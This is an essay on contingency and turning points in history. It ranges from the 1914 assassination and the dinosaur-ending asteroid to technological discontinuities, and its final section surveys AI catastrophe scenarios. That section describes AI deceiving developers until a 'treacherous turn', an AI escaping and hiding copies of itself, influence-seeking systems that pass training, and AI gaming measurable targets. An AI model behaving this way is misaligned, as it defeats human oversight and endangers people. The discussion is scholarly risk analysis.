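On 28 June 1914, six young men waited in Sarajevo along the route of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. One of them threw a bomb, which missed and exploded under the next car. Later that morning the archduke set out to visit one of the wounded. Nobody had told his driver about a change of route, so the car took a wrong turn and stopped close to Gavrilo Princip, another of the six, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

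Franz Ferdinand's assassination depended heavily on chance, but the war may not have. Europe had two opposed alliances and military plans that favoured whichever side mobilised first. It had come through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans in the previous ten years. This evidence suggests that the assassination was a trigger, and that some later crisis would have led to war if Princip had missed.

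Jones and Olken remark that their results, taken literally, suggest that the First World War might have begun even if the attempt on Archduke Franz Ferdinand had failed. The results are weak evidence for this, because the data exclude the archduke, who was not yet the ruler, and the average effect of assassinations is a poor guide to the effect of one that happened amid such tension.

The earlier crises also support the other side, because each of them ended without a general war. Franz Ferdinand had opposed war with Serbia, while the head of the army, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had called for it 25 times in 1913 alone. By killing Franz Ferdinand, Princip gave the war party an excuse and removed one of its strongest opponents. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argues that few other events could have done both, and that the conditions for war might have passed within a few years.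 German generals feared that Russia would be too strong to fight by about 1917, which made war more attractive to them in 1914 but might have made them less willing to fight later.

Even after the shooting, war was not inevitable. On 5 July the German emperor promised Austria-Hungary his support, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum designed to be rejected. If either government had held back, the assassination might now be remembered as a minor event in Balkan history. Princip was an eventful man, in Hook's sense, because a driver's mistake put him at a point where his action could change what followed. Several more such points came after it, and at each a few dozen ministers, monarchs and generals could have chosen differently. The July decisions, rather than the wrong turn, may therefore be the most contingent part of the story.

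### Critical junctures

In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) draw on the study of political institutions to propose an explanation for why a few people's decisions matter much more at some times than at others. Economic, cultural and organisational pressures usually leave politicians with few realistic options. At a critical juncture, these constraints loosen for a relatively short time, so powerful people have more options and their choices can have much larger consequences. Those choices then help to create institutions that reinforce themselves, and the alternatives become harder to return to.

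On this theory, leaders usually have little effect on the course of history, roughly as Tolstoy thought, but occasionally they shape it, roughly as Carlyle thought. The theory also differs from Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which many small choices by buyers who have no power over one another determine the outcome. At a political juncture, the people choosing may already be powerful, and they may know that their choice will have lasting effects.

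Anyone can call a period a critical juncture once they know what came after it. Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars often use the idea casually, to begin a narrative. Other scholars explain a juncture's outcome entirely by earlier conditions. If those conditions determined the outcome, the decisions made at the time didn't change it, and the period fails the test of contingency.

They address this by reconstructing the decisions step by step and asking what else the people involved could plausibly have done. This is fairly easy for July 1914, since the governments left records of their arguments and some participants wanted to wait. It is harder for Mexico in 1520, because most surviving accounts of Tlaxcala's debate come from people who had reasons to praise the side that won.

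A critical juncture need not end in change. Constraints can loosen and leaders can consider drastic alternatives before the old arrangements return. By this standard, the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons were plausibly a critical juncture for controlling them, even though the Baruch Plan failed and nobody launched a preventive war.

Such cases are easy to overlook. Like the femtorisks that Frank and colleagues describe, Cortés, the atomic bomb and Sarajevo are famous because of what followed, and few people study royal visits that ended safely. Jones and Olken's list of assassination attempts is a fairer sample because it includes the leaders who survived. A similar list of attempted conquests would have to count Narváez's failed march into Florida equally with the fall of Tenochtitlan.

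## Turning points in the history of life and of human societies

Leaders and conquerors have changed particular states, but the clearest case of one event changing life across the whole planet is an asteroid impact about 66 million years ago. The asteroid, roughly 10 kilometres across, hit what is now the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico and left a crater 200 kilometres wide.

### The asteroid

About 76 per cent of species died out, according to *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring*. They included the flying reptiles called pterosaurs, most marine reptiles, the ammonites (shelled relatives of squid) and every dinosaur except the birds. The study examined fossil fish that died on the day of the impact. Their bones grew in yearly cycles, like tree rings, and stopped growing in the northern spring. The season may have affected which species survived, since animals in the south were heading into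 winter.

*The end-Cretaceous plant extinction* describes the asteroid impact as the only event in Earth's history that destroyed environments and species worldwide in a geological instant. Particles in the air caused a winter that may have frozen even the tropics. More than half of plant species disappeared in the parts of North and South America with good fossil records.

Some life came back quickly. *Life before impact in the Chicxulub area* reports that the crater itself became habitable within a few years, although changes among plankton and plants there took place over roughly 100,000 years. Night lizards survived near the impact (*Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact*). Most major lineages of flowering plants survived too, and *No phylogenetic evidence for angiosperm mass extinction at the Cretaceous–Palaeogene (K-Pg) boundary* reports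 that their rise to dominance sped up afterwards. Flowering plants now make up about 78 per cent of land plant species.

The pterosaurs and ammonites never returned, but mammals eventually took over many of the roles that dinosaurs had filled. Whether the change counts as permanent therefore depends on which outcome matters. Large animals were grazing on land again after some millions of years, but the kinds of animals alive had changed for good, and humans are one result of that change.

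The mass extinction could easily not have happened. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* attributes it mainly to soot and estimates, based on where the asteroid could have struck, that the chance of a mass extinction was only about 13 per cent. That estimate depends on the assumption about soot. Even if that assumption is wrong, the Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a slightly different orbit would have prevented the impact.

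Some researchers also link the extinction to huge volcanic eruptions in India. *Bottom-Water Conditions in a Marine Basin after the Cretaceous–Paleogene Impact Event* mentions this debate but treats the impact and the extinction as simultaneous. If the eruptions had already put life under severe strain, the asteroid would look more like a trigger. Even so, another asteroid that large was unlikely to hit soon, because they strike the Earth only about once in 100 million years.

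The impact does well on all four tests of a decisive moment, so it is good evidence that one event can redirect a complex system. But the impact came from outside the system it changed, and nobody chose it, so it is no evidence that anyone inside such a system could change its course on purpose.

### Oxygen and the hard steps

Microbes changed the planet just as thoroughly, but much more slowly. For roughly the first half of the Earth's 4.6 billion years, the air contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria evolved a way of using sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) estimates that oxygen took about another half a billion years to build up, because it kept reacting with methane and with material from the Earth's interior. Once it passed a few parts per million, it rose quickly and never fell back.

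Geologists call this the Great Oxidation Event. It resembles a tipping point because a long build-up led to a fast change, and the result has lasted more than two billion years. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago.

Whether any of this was contingent depends on how likely cyanobacteria were to evolve. That question is part of a larger dispute, which the physicist Brandon Carter began in 1983. He noticed that the time humans took to appear is similar to the total time for which the Earth can support life. This match is surprising, because evolution and the ageing of the sun have little to do with each other. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. Carter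 concluded that human evolution required at least one "hard step", a step that would take longer on average than the time available.

Suppose intelligence requires two hard steps, and each takes on average ten times as long as a planet stays habitable. Only about one planet in 200 will complete both. On those planets, the first step happens on average about a third of the way through the habitable period and the second about two thirds of the way through. If each step took ten times longer still, only about one planet in 20,000 would succeed, but the timing on the successful planets would hardly change. In general, if a planet is habitable for a time T and completes n hard steps, the average time of step m is

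mT / (n + 1)

The timing of humans' appearance is a clue to how many hard steps there were, but not to how hard they were. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, which fits a single step. More recent estimates are closer to 5.7 billion years, because the sun is growing brighter. On those estimates, humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through, which fits four steps. Watson also allows for long delays when the next step was impossible, such as the wait for oxygen. If these delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the best fit is between two and three steps. His candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the complex cells that make up animals and plants, and humans.

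Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). From the dates of four transitions, they inferred that such steps would normally take longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But they assumed at the start that the expected waiting time was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between two limits. Their result depends a good deal on this assumption, because the dates cannot rule out extremely long waiting times, and so raising the upper limit makes the steps look harder.

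Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. An event is usually considered a hard step because it happened only once, but they argue that it might look unique for other reasons. One is that later examples died out without leaving a trace. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria, independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthetic structures had been acquired from bacteria twice.

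The first lineage to fill a role may also prevent a repeat, by crowding out newcomers or destroying the conditions that allowed it to arise. For example, life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and living things later added it.

Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. They estimate that people need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and that open fires need about 88 per cent. The air reached those levels reliably only after 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. They present their account as a testable alternative to Carter's and don't claim to have refuted him.

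In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that any one of the steps might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he points out that the gaps between them are roughly equal, and roughly as long as the time the Earth has left. A series of hard steps would explain this, whereas it looks like a coincidence if the steps only depended on the right conditions. He also thinks Mills and colleagues fail to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Watson adds that a technological species could apparently have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years, so oxygen does not explain the whole delay.

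The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because researchers use it to choose candidate hard steps. Watson rejects several early transitions partly because they happened too close together. Telescopes may provide better evidence. If they find many Earth-like planets with oxygen produced by life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis was probably not a hard step. Watson expects that we will almost certainly find no such planets.

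If Carter was right, a few accidents, some perhaps in a single cell, did more to settle the future of life than anything since, though their effects took hundreds of millions of years to appear. But if Mills and colleagues are right, the broad course of evolution was fairly predictable, and chance mostly decided which lineage followed that course first. Nobody can test these views by replaying the Earth's history, as Lenski's laboratory replayed the evolution of its bacteria.

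### The spread of farming

People began farming independently in about a dozen regions after the last ice age, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020). Because farming began separately in so many places, no single village can have decided whether humanity would farm. Farming then spread over thousands of years through competition for land, and foragers had to move, take up farming or die.

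The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to make such a choice together, and he thinks that if they had, most would have chosen to remain foragers.

The evidence that early farmers were less healthy comes mainly from their skeletons, which in many places have more tooth decay and more marks of infection and poor nutrition than those of earlier foragers. Some anthropologists warn that such marks can mislead. An illness leaves a trace in bone only if the person lives with it for a while, so a skeleton without marks may belong to someone who died quickly. But the pattern appears at enough sites that a real decline in health is the more likely explanation, though it probably varied by region.

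Farming changed human life more than any battle did, and the change has lasted. The change was mostly not contingent, because people somewhere would almost certainly have started farming, although different crops and languages could have spread with it.

### Thousands of years of states

The Seshat: Global History Databank records more than 1,500 variables for hundreds of past societies, from Neolithic villages to empires. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and his colleagues combined 51 of these variables into nine measures, such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. As Shin and colleagues recount, a single score accounts for 77 per cent of the variation across the nine measures. A society with a large population usually also had a large capital, officials, written records and some form of money. Scores nearly always rose over time.

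Shin and colleagues show that this apparently steady progress along one path is an average, which can hide changes of direction. They examined the next most important pattern in the data, which accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation. Societies first grew mainly in size. Growth in size then slowed relative to improvements in writing, record-keeping and money, and became dominant again once those had developed. Upper Egypt was near the first turning point in about 3600 BC and the second in about 2100 BC. Nearly all Old World societies followed this route, while those in the Americas often did not.

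The turning points that Shin and colleagues call thresholds are closer to bottlenecks than to tipping points. Egypt took about 1,500 years to get from the first to the second, and nothing in the data suggests that passing the first was enough to bring about the second.

Other researchers see more abrupt change. Turchin and Gavrilets, in *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution*, describe rapid change between periods of apparent stasis. *The two types of society* sorts data from the Seshat databank into clusters and concludes that societies take a limited number of forms. Such clusters might be stable states with a tipping point between them. But Shin and colleagues, who found a similar clustering, traced it to the way the databank combines regions whose records begin at different dates and levels of complexity.

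How sudden a change appears also depends on how detailed the record is. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* raises the question of whether apparently sudden changes are many small ones recorded in too little detail. The Seshat database typically has one entry per century, so a reform that took three generations can look instantaneous. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes smaller bursts of change in the stone tool record, even within the long periods when little changed.

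*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported causes were more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. This fits a history in which many states shaped the outcome, each adopting whatever helped it survive against its neighbours. However, many of these studies use the same database, Seshat, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that about 30 per cent of the works it reviewed engage with Seshat.

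Individual states collapsed, sometimes repeatedly. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies sometimes became less complex, though increases in complexity were more common. Writing and money outlasted nearly every government that used them, because other societies had copied them by the time those governments fell.

### Jumps in technology

New technology might allow more sudden changes than institutions do. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last updated substantially in 2020. It measured each jump by how many years early the progress came, compared with the earlier rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, a hundred years of progress have taken five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

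AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these came from patchy data, and only 14 of the 39 stood out clearly from the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced all 14.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
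| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
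| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives for their weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

A jump on a graph is a poor guide to historical importance. Several of these jumps changed very little. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. After the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Conversely, AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and no clear one in book production after the printing press. Nuclear weapons were an important jump, but the American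 monopoly on them lasted only four years.

Some jumps came from steady progress that passed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until they could fly that far. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Grace thinks that someone following the progress of rockets could likewise have predicted the jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

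Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large and clear discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. On average, such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. A separate survey of 50 technologies, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big discontinuities in 12 and supposes that a third of those, or 8 per cent of all 50, would pass the stricter test.

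Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the faster progress that follows a jump matters more than the jump itself.

### Forced labour in Peru

Economists have also tried to trace the effects of particular decisions over centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied a system of forced labour that Spain imposed in 1573 and abolished in 1812. Villages inside a fixed area of Peru and Bolivia had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared places just inside and just outside the boundary, along a stretch where the land and people had been similar before the system began.

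Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 per cent less than those outside, and their children were about 6 percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. Dell traces much of the difference to the lack of large landowners inside the boundary. Spain had kept large estates out of the area so that they would not compete with the mines for workers. Estates grew up outside it, and their owners had the influence to get roads built. Villages inside got fewer roads, and more of their people remained subsistence farmers.

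Morgan Kelly questioned many findings of this kind in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a hundred districts may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases. Kelly replaced the historical variables in 27 published studies with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern data better than the historical variables did.

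This problem affects Dell's comparison across a boundary less than it affects comparisons of whole countries, but her comparison still relies on one boundary and on villages that are close together. Published evidence is also biased toward lasting effects, because a policy whose effects vanished within fifty years rarely becomes the subject of a famous paper.

The Spanish government made the decision deliberately, to get silver. Even if Dell's estimates are exactly right, the government did not intend to make these villages poor two centuries later.

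### Whether the past is a fair test

Changes that were abrupt, deliberate and permanent are rare in this record, and those that come closest, such as the eradication of smallpox, were narrow in scope. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Nobody had an interest in keeping smallpox going, but some people usually do have an interest in preserving a religion or a form of government.

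Assadi points to constitutions and world religions as choices that have lasted. He quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". They have lasted less than 250 years so far. The major religions have lasted much longer, but they have split and changed in ways their founders could hardly have foreseen.

For most of history, though, nobody could have made a decision for the whole world. An Egyptian pharaoh could not have governed Peru or destroyed it. Assadi argues that this limits what we can infer from the past about whether people will choose their future. A fairer test might start in 1945, when a few governments began to acquire weapons that could threaten civilisation. If the chance of a decisive event had been 1 per cent a year since then, there would still be about a 44 per cent chance of having seen none. At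 3 per cent a year, it would be about 8 per cent. Eighty years without a decisive event are therefore good evidence against a very high risk, but too few to distinguish a moderate risk from a tiny one.

They are even weaker evidence about extinction, because no one would be here to record it if it had happened. Carter's argument depends on the same kind of selection effect, since observers exist only on planets that completed every step.

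The most durable changes in the history of life lasted for identifiable reasons. Dinosaurs never came back because no breeding population remained. Oxygen stayed in the air because the organisms that made it kept making more. Human rulers have rarely been able to eliminate every rival or keep their successors from changing course. MacAskill argues that history's constant change may end, and his reasons suggest that technology might remove those obstacles. But anyone who predicts a permanent political outcome should be able to explain what would stop rivals and successors from undoing it, as they undid earlier ones.

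## Sudden and gradual routes to an AI catastrophe

No AI system has taken over a country, so people who study the danger often write scenarios, which are stories of how today's world might lead to disaster. Writing a scenario can help them check whether each step could plausibly cause the next and spot missing steps, such as why nobody switches the system off. But it can't measure how likely the disaster is.

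If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Extra detail can only make a story less likely, though it often makes it more convincing. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, remarks that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. But it is also a mistake to dismiss a danger because every particular story about it seems far-fetched, since hundreds of unlikely stories can share one likely cause.

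### A sudden takeover

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* rests on two ideas. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not care about people. The other is that many different goals give an AI reasons to take the same steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from turning it off. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone because people might interfere and their bodies contain useful atoms.

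An AI with such a goal would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". The takeover would seem sudden to people, though the AI might have prepared for years.

Kasirzadeh describes how the takeover might spread. The AI first gains computing power, which makes it better at gaining money, factories and energy, and these bring more computing power. On this account, nothing would hold back the AI the way starvation reduces the number of predators when they eat too much of their prey.

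Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic version of the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train a huge network until it performs well, rather than writing goals into it, so the AI ends up with whatever goals the training happened to produce. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, after which humans invented calorie-free sweeteners. In the book's fictional example, an AI called Sable escapes from its developer, hides copies of itself, and acquires money and human helpers long before people understand what is happening.

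Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a real AI would win. They compare the conflict to a chess game against a strong program, in which an amateur can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison is fair if the AI is that much stronger and has enough resources to work with. But chess has fixed rules and gives both sides equal forces, whereas an AI would start with few resources in a world that people control.

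### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity has only one chance to get this right. Developers can survive their mistakes and fix them only until an AI is able to overpower everyone. The methods they develop before that point have to work the first time under the conditions that follow it. Engineers who build space probes face a similar problem, because they can test a probe on the ground but usually can't repair it after launch.

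Christiano answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must succeed on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems may also deceive their developers or pursue the wrong goals, and researchers can study how this happens and which remedies work.

The disagreement is largely about which faults appear early. Suppose a way of training AI has 20 dangerous faults, of which 15 show up in weaker systems and 5 only in systems strong enough to take over. Careful testing of the weaker systems could remove the 15 but could not reveal the other 5. If AI improves in small steps, each new system will resemble the last, and the number of late faults may be very small. A treacherous turn would still be one of them, because an AI that is waiting until it can win has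 a reason to pass every test before then.

Christiano's reply therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If anyone builds an AI capable of taking over, there will be a first one, but the chance that it goes wrong depends on what people have learned in the years before. The argument also assumes that there would be no other AIs of similar strength to help contain the first one.

### The perfect storm

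Kasirzadeh calls the idea of an abrupt, large-scale AI catastrophe the decisive hypothesis. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

To compare the two, she uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She describes four stages:

- perturbation: something goes wrong in one place, such as a fault in an AI model
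- propagation: the effects spread along existing connections, as when a trading error sets off automatic responses at other firms
- cascade: the effects grow, because systems build on one another's mistakes or feed them back
- transition: the whole system passes a tipping point and changes state, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure

A sudden takeover and a gradual collapse both go through these stages. In the takeover, one superintelligence causes the trouble and can reach almost every part of society. In the collapse, many ordinary AI systems each cause trouble in a few places, and these troubles make one another worse.

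Kasirzadeh traces this process in the economy, politics and the military. If AI replaces many office workers, people who already have money can adapt most easily, which widens the gap between rich and poor. A government that watches its citizens more closely may provoke resistance, and then respond with more surveillance. Military uses of AI influence what researchers develop and how countries treat one another. Each of the three affects the other two, for example when economic interests shape the rules for AI.

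Her main scenario, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as that person responds. Criminals have taken control of millions of household devices, including fridges and mirrors, and use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Constant surveillance discourages people from saying what they think.

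Civilisation survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Years of false stories have left them with little trust in one another or in the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. Faults in medical and communications systems add to the chaos. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

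The scenario is coherent, but it poorly illustrates a society falling to a modest shock, because a coordinated attack on three continents' electricity would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A blackout in one country would have better tested how much the earlier damage mattered.

It also explains the collapse better than it explains why nobody recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But those economies mostly recovered. Interconnection could explain why a collapse would reach every country, but survivors might still rebuild over the next thousand years. The loss would be permanent only if something else also happened, such as extinction, the exhaustion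 of a resource needed for rebuilding, or the rise of a regime that takes over the ruins and can't be removed.

Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks researchers could monitor for critical thresholds and test her hypothesis with computer simulations. Early-warning signals have worked poorly for beehives and lakes, so they may not help much with a civilisation. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is fair, but no scenario can show that the two are equally likely.

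### Nuclear war and financial crises

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction. Her commentary responds to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who set out four ways humanity might survive AI, any one of which is enough in their model. Progress might stop for technical reasons, people might ban dangerous AI, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might become able to detect and disable any dangerous system.

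Vredenburgh compares decisive risks to nuclear war, which a few people with centralised control could start on purpose. She compares what she calls aggregative risks to a financial crisis, in which many connected banks become fragile together and a shock then exposes their shared weakness. This can happen even if no bank is powerful enough to manipulate the world economy. If AI is dangerous in this second way, halting technical progress might not prevent a catastrophe, because institutions could keep adopting existing AI until they became dangerously dependent on it.

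The distinction also affects what people can learn from accidents. Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh finds this convincing for decisive risks but less so for some aggregative ones. For example, while banks were running down their cash reserves, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules. The system seemed sound until it was weak enough for a shock to bring it down.

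Her two comparisons differ mostly in how many people would have to act differently to prevent the disaster. They differ less clearly in speed, since leaders might stumble into a nuclear war after decades of rising tension, and a financial crisis can take a weekend.

### Failure without a single culprit

Christiano, Critch and Kulveit each describe a failure that no single AI or person brings about on purpose. They disagree about how much the AI systems are to blame.

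Christiano's essay has two parts. In the first, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can easily measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an automated police force might lower the reported figures by hiding information and intimidating people who complain. Investors might grow rich on paper while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. People correct these problems until the job becomes too complicated for them, and then they hand it to more AI systems that also pursue measurable targets.

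In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, so a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well. It would remain useful for as long as that helped it gain influence. The danger comes when society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. During a war or a natural disaster, a few systems might stop behaving as intended, which would disrupt conditions for others and make them fail too.

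Christiano distinguishes this from an ordinary accident because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people can't get rid of them, which makes the loss irreversible. It could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happens, then discover that the forces they would use to regain control don't respond either.

People might miss the warning signs. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that similar AI agents checking one another's work may all make the same mistake, which then looks like agreement. Christiano adds that people who are good at correcting small failures may never see the medium-sized failure that might have persuaded them to pay for a proper solution.

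He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, and his second part depends on them. Without them, the first part still describes a disappointing future, but it is less clear why later generations couldn't improve it.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on the relationships between systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he describes processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Any of them can walk in front, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the missing friend usually catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

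Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies buy software that can do most of a manager's work, and those that don't buy it fall behind. Highly automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because people slow them down. These companies supply so many cheap goods that regulators struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in a third the banks automate to keep up. In all three, the companies use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humans die out.

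By the time people agree that something is wrong, they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. Critch calls this step irreversible because governments can't shut the companies down without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them.

An automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as efficient as any rival and still spend its profits on things they wanted. But shareholders who bear only a small part of the harm from their company's pollution may let it continue, like herders who each add a cow to a shared pasture. So even well-behaved AI could produce the production web if nobody could enforce limits on the whole economy. AI could also help people negotiate such limits, so the outcome depends partly on whether governments act before they lose the power to enforce them.

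*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that people could lose control of civilisation even if no AI seeks power and AI improves only in small steps. Economies now need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make and spread it. This gives ordinary people some influence over all three. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people.

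The losses also reinforce one another. Workers who lose their wages have less political influence, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to listen to them. AI-made culture might persuade people that handing over more decisions is sensible. The change becomes irreversible when people no longer have anything that institutions need or the power to change those institutions. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that this danger would remain even if every AI did exactly what it was told. His personal estimate of the chance of "doom" by 2100 was 70 to 80 per cent.

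### Whether obedient AI would be enough

Tom Davidson disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the story need either AI with the wrong goals or a few people who gain too much power. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. And he argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI has the right goals, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

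Suppose wages disappear, but people own shares and have AI advisers that invest for them as well as any machine could. They might stay rich without working, but their wealth would depend entirely on the state continuing to enforce their property rights. If they lost that wealth, they couldn't earn more as workers can today, because their labour would be worthless. The many people who own few shares or none would need the state even more.

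Formal ownership may also give less control than it seems to. The British tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend it. Kings lost that power partly through open conflict. Parliament's forces defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. If people gave up power to AI in a similar way, the change could take centuries and still include several sharp struggles, any of which might have ended differently.

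Davidson's objection is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would follow from obedient AI alone. Leaders with obedient AI advisers would probably see the danger coming. But that would not be enough to prevent it if each country feared that its rivals would race ahead, or if today's leaders would accept a comfortable century for themselves even if it left everyone who came later worse off. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats surviving the first phase as only half the task. In the second phase, people would have to keep control of a world in which AI was better than they were at almost everything, by a growing margin.

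### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios portray people as far too passive. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and for leaving out political conflict. Workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike, and American screenwriters won rules on its use in 2023. Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise.

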